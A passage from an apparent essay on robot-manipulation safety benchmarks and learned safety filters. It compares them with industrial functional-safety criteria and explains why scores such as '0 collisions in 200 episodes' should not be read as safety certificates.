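| A stated probability of dangerous failure | No estimate; 3 touches in 16 episodes |
| No single fault removes the protection | One external camera supplies both policy and filter, and one laptop runs both |
| A defined safe state | If the filter finds no permitted command, the robot executes the policy's original one |
| A worst-case response time | Typical and 99th-percentile times |

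The first row compares two different things. The performance level describes how rarely the equipment fails dangerously, whereas the 3 touches happened while the equipment was apparently working. A filter could run on reliable hardware and still miss the bottle, so it would need evidence on both counts. Testing alone can't realistically establish the hardware's reliability. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours at 95% confidence would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years on one arm. Engineers therefore rely on duplicated channels, automatic self-checks and known component failure rates. No equivalent table of failure rates exists for a neural network that has to recognise a hand.

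The problems in the other rows are easier to fix. A second camera and a separate computer would remove the shared faults, and the filter could trigger a stop when it finds no permitted command or loses track of the hazard. A stop would keep the arm from driving into a moving hand, but it wouldn't prevent every contact.

A learned filter may not need certification if something else protects people. Collaborative arms such as the UR7e have certified safety functions that limit speed and force regardless of what the policy commands, but these functions do not account for objects such as glasses or mugs. It would be sensible to rely on them to protect people and to use the learned filter to protect a glass, since a failure of the filter would then only break the glass.

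### Will people read the scores as certificates?

Fan and colleagues state that their safety rate measures compliance with the chosen limits and does not certify physical safety. This is reasonable, because a benchmark is useful if it finds failures and shows which of two methods has fewer, and a simulator can do both without being accurate enough to predict injuries. If researchers had needed to meet industrial reliability requirements before publishing a collision rate, they would have published hardly any, and the unsafe successes would have gone unreported.

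People can quote the score without the disclaimer in the text. The results tables have a column headed "Safety", and the 200-newton limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, so a buyer could think that a policy with a high score meets the standard, even though the scenes contain no people.

Even the most successful policies often break a safety limit, so there is little risk now that anyone will mistake a benchmark score for proof of safety. That risk will grow as scores improve. If a policy completes 200 test episodes without a collision, its developer might advertise it as "100% safe", but the result can't rule out a true collision rate of 1.5%. At that rate, a robot that performs one task per minute would hit something almost once an hour. Benchmarks could make the mistake less likely by printing the upper limit on the collision rate next to the score, as in "0 collisions in 200 episodes, true rate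 up to 1.5%".
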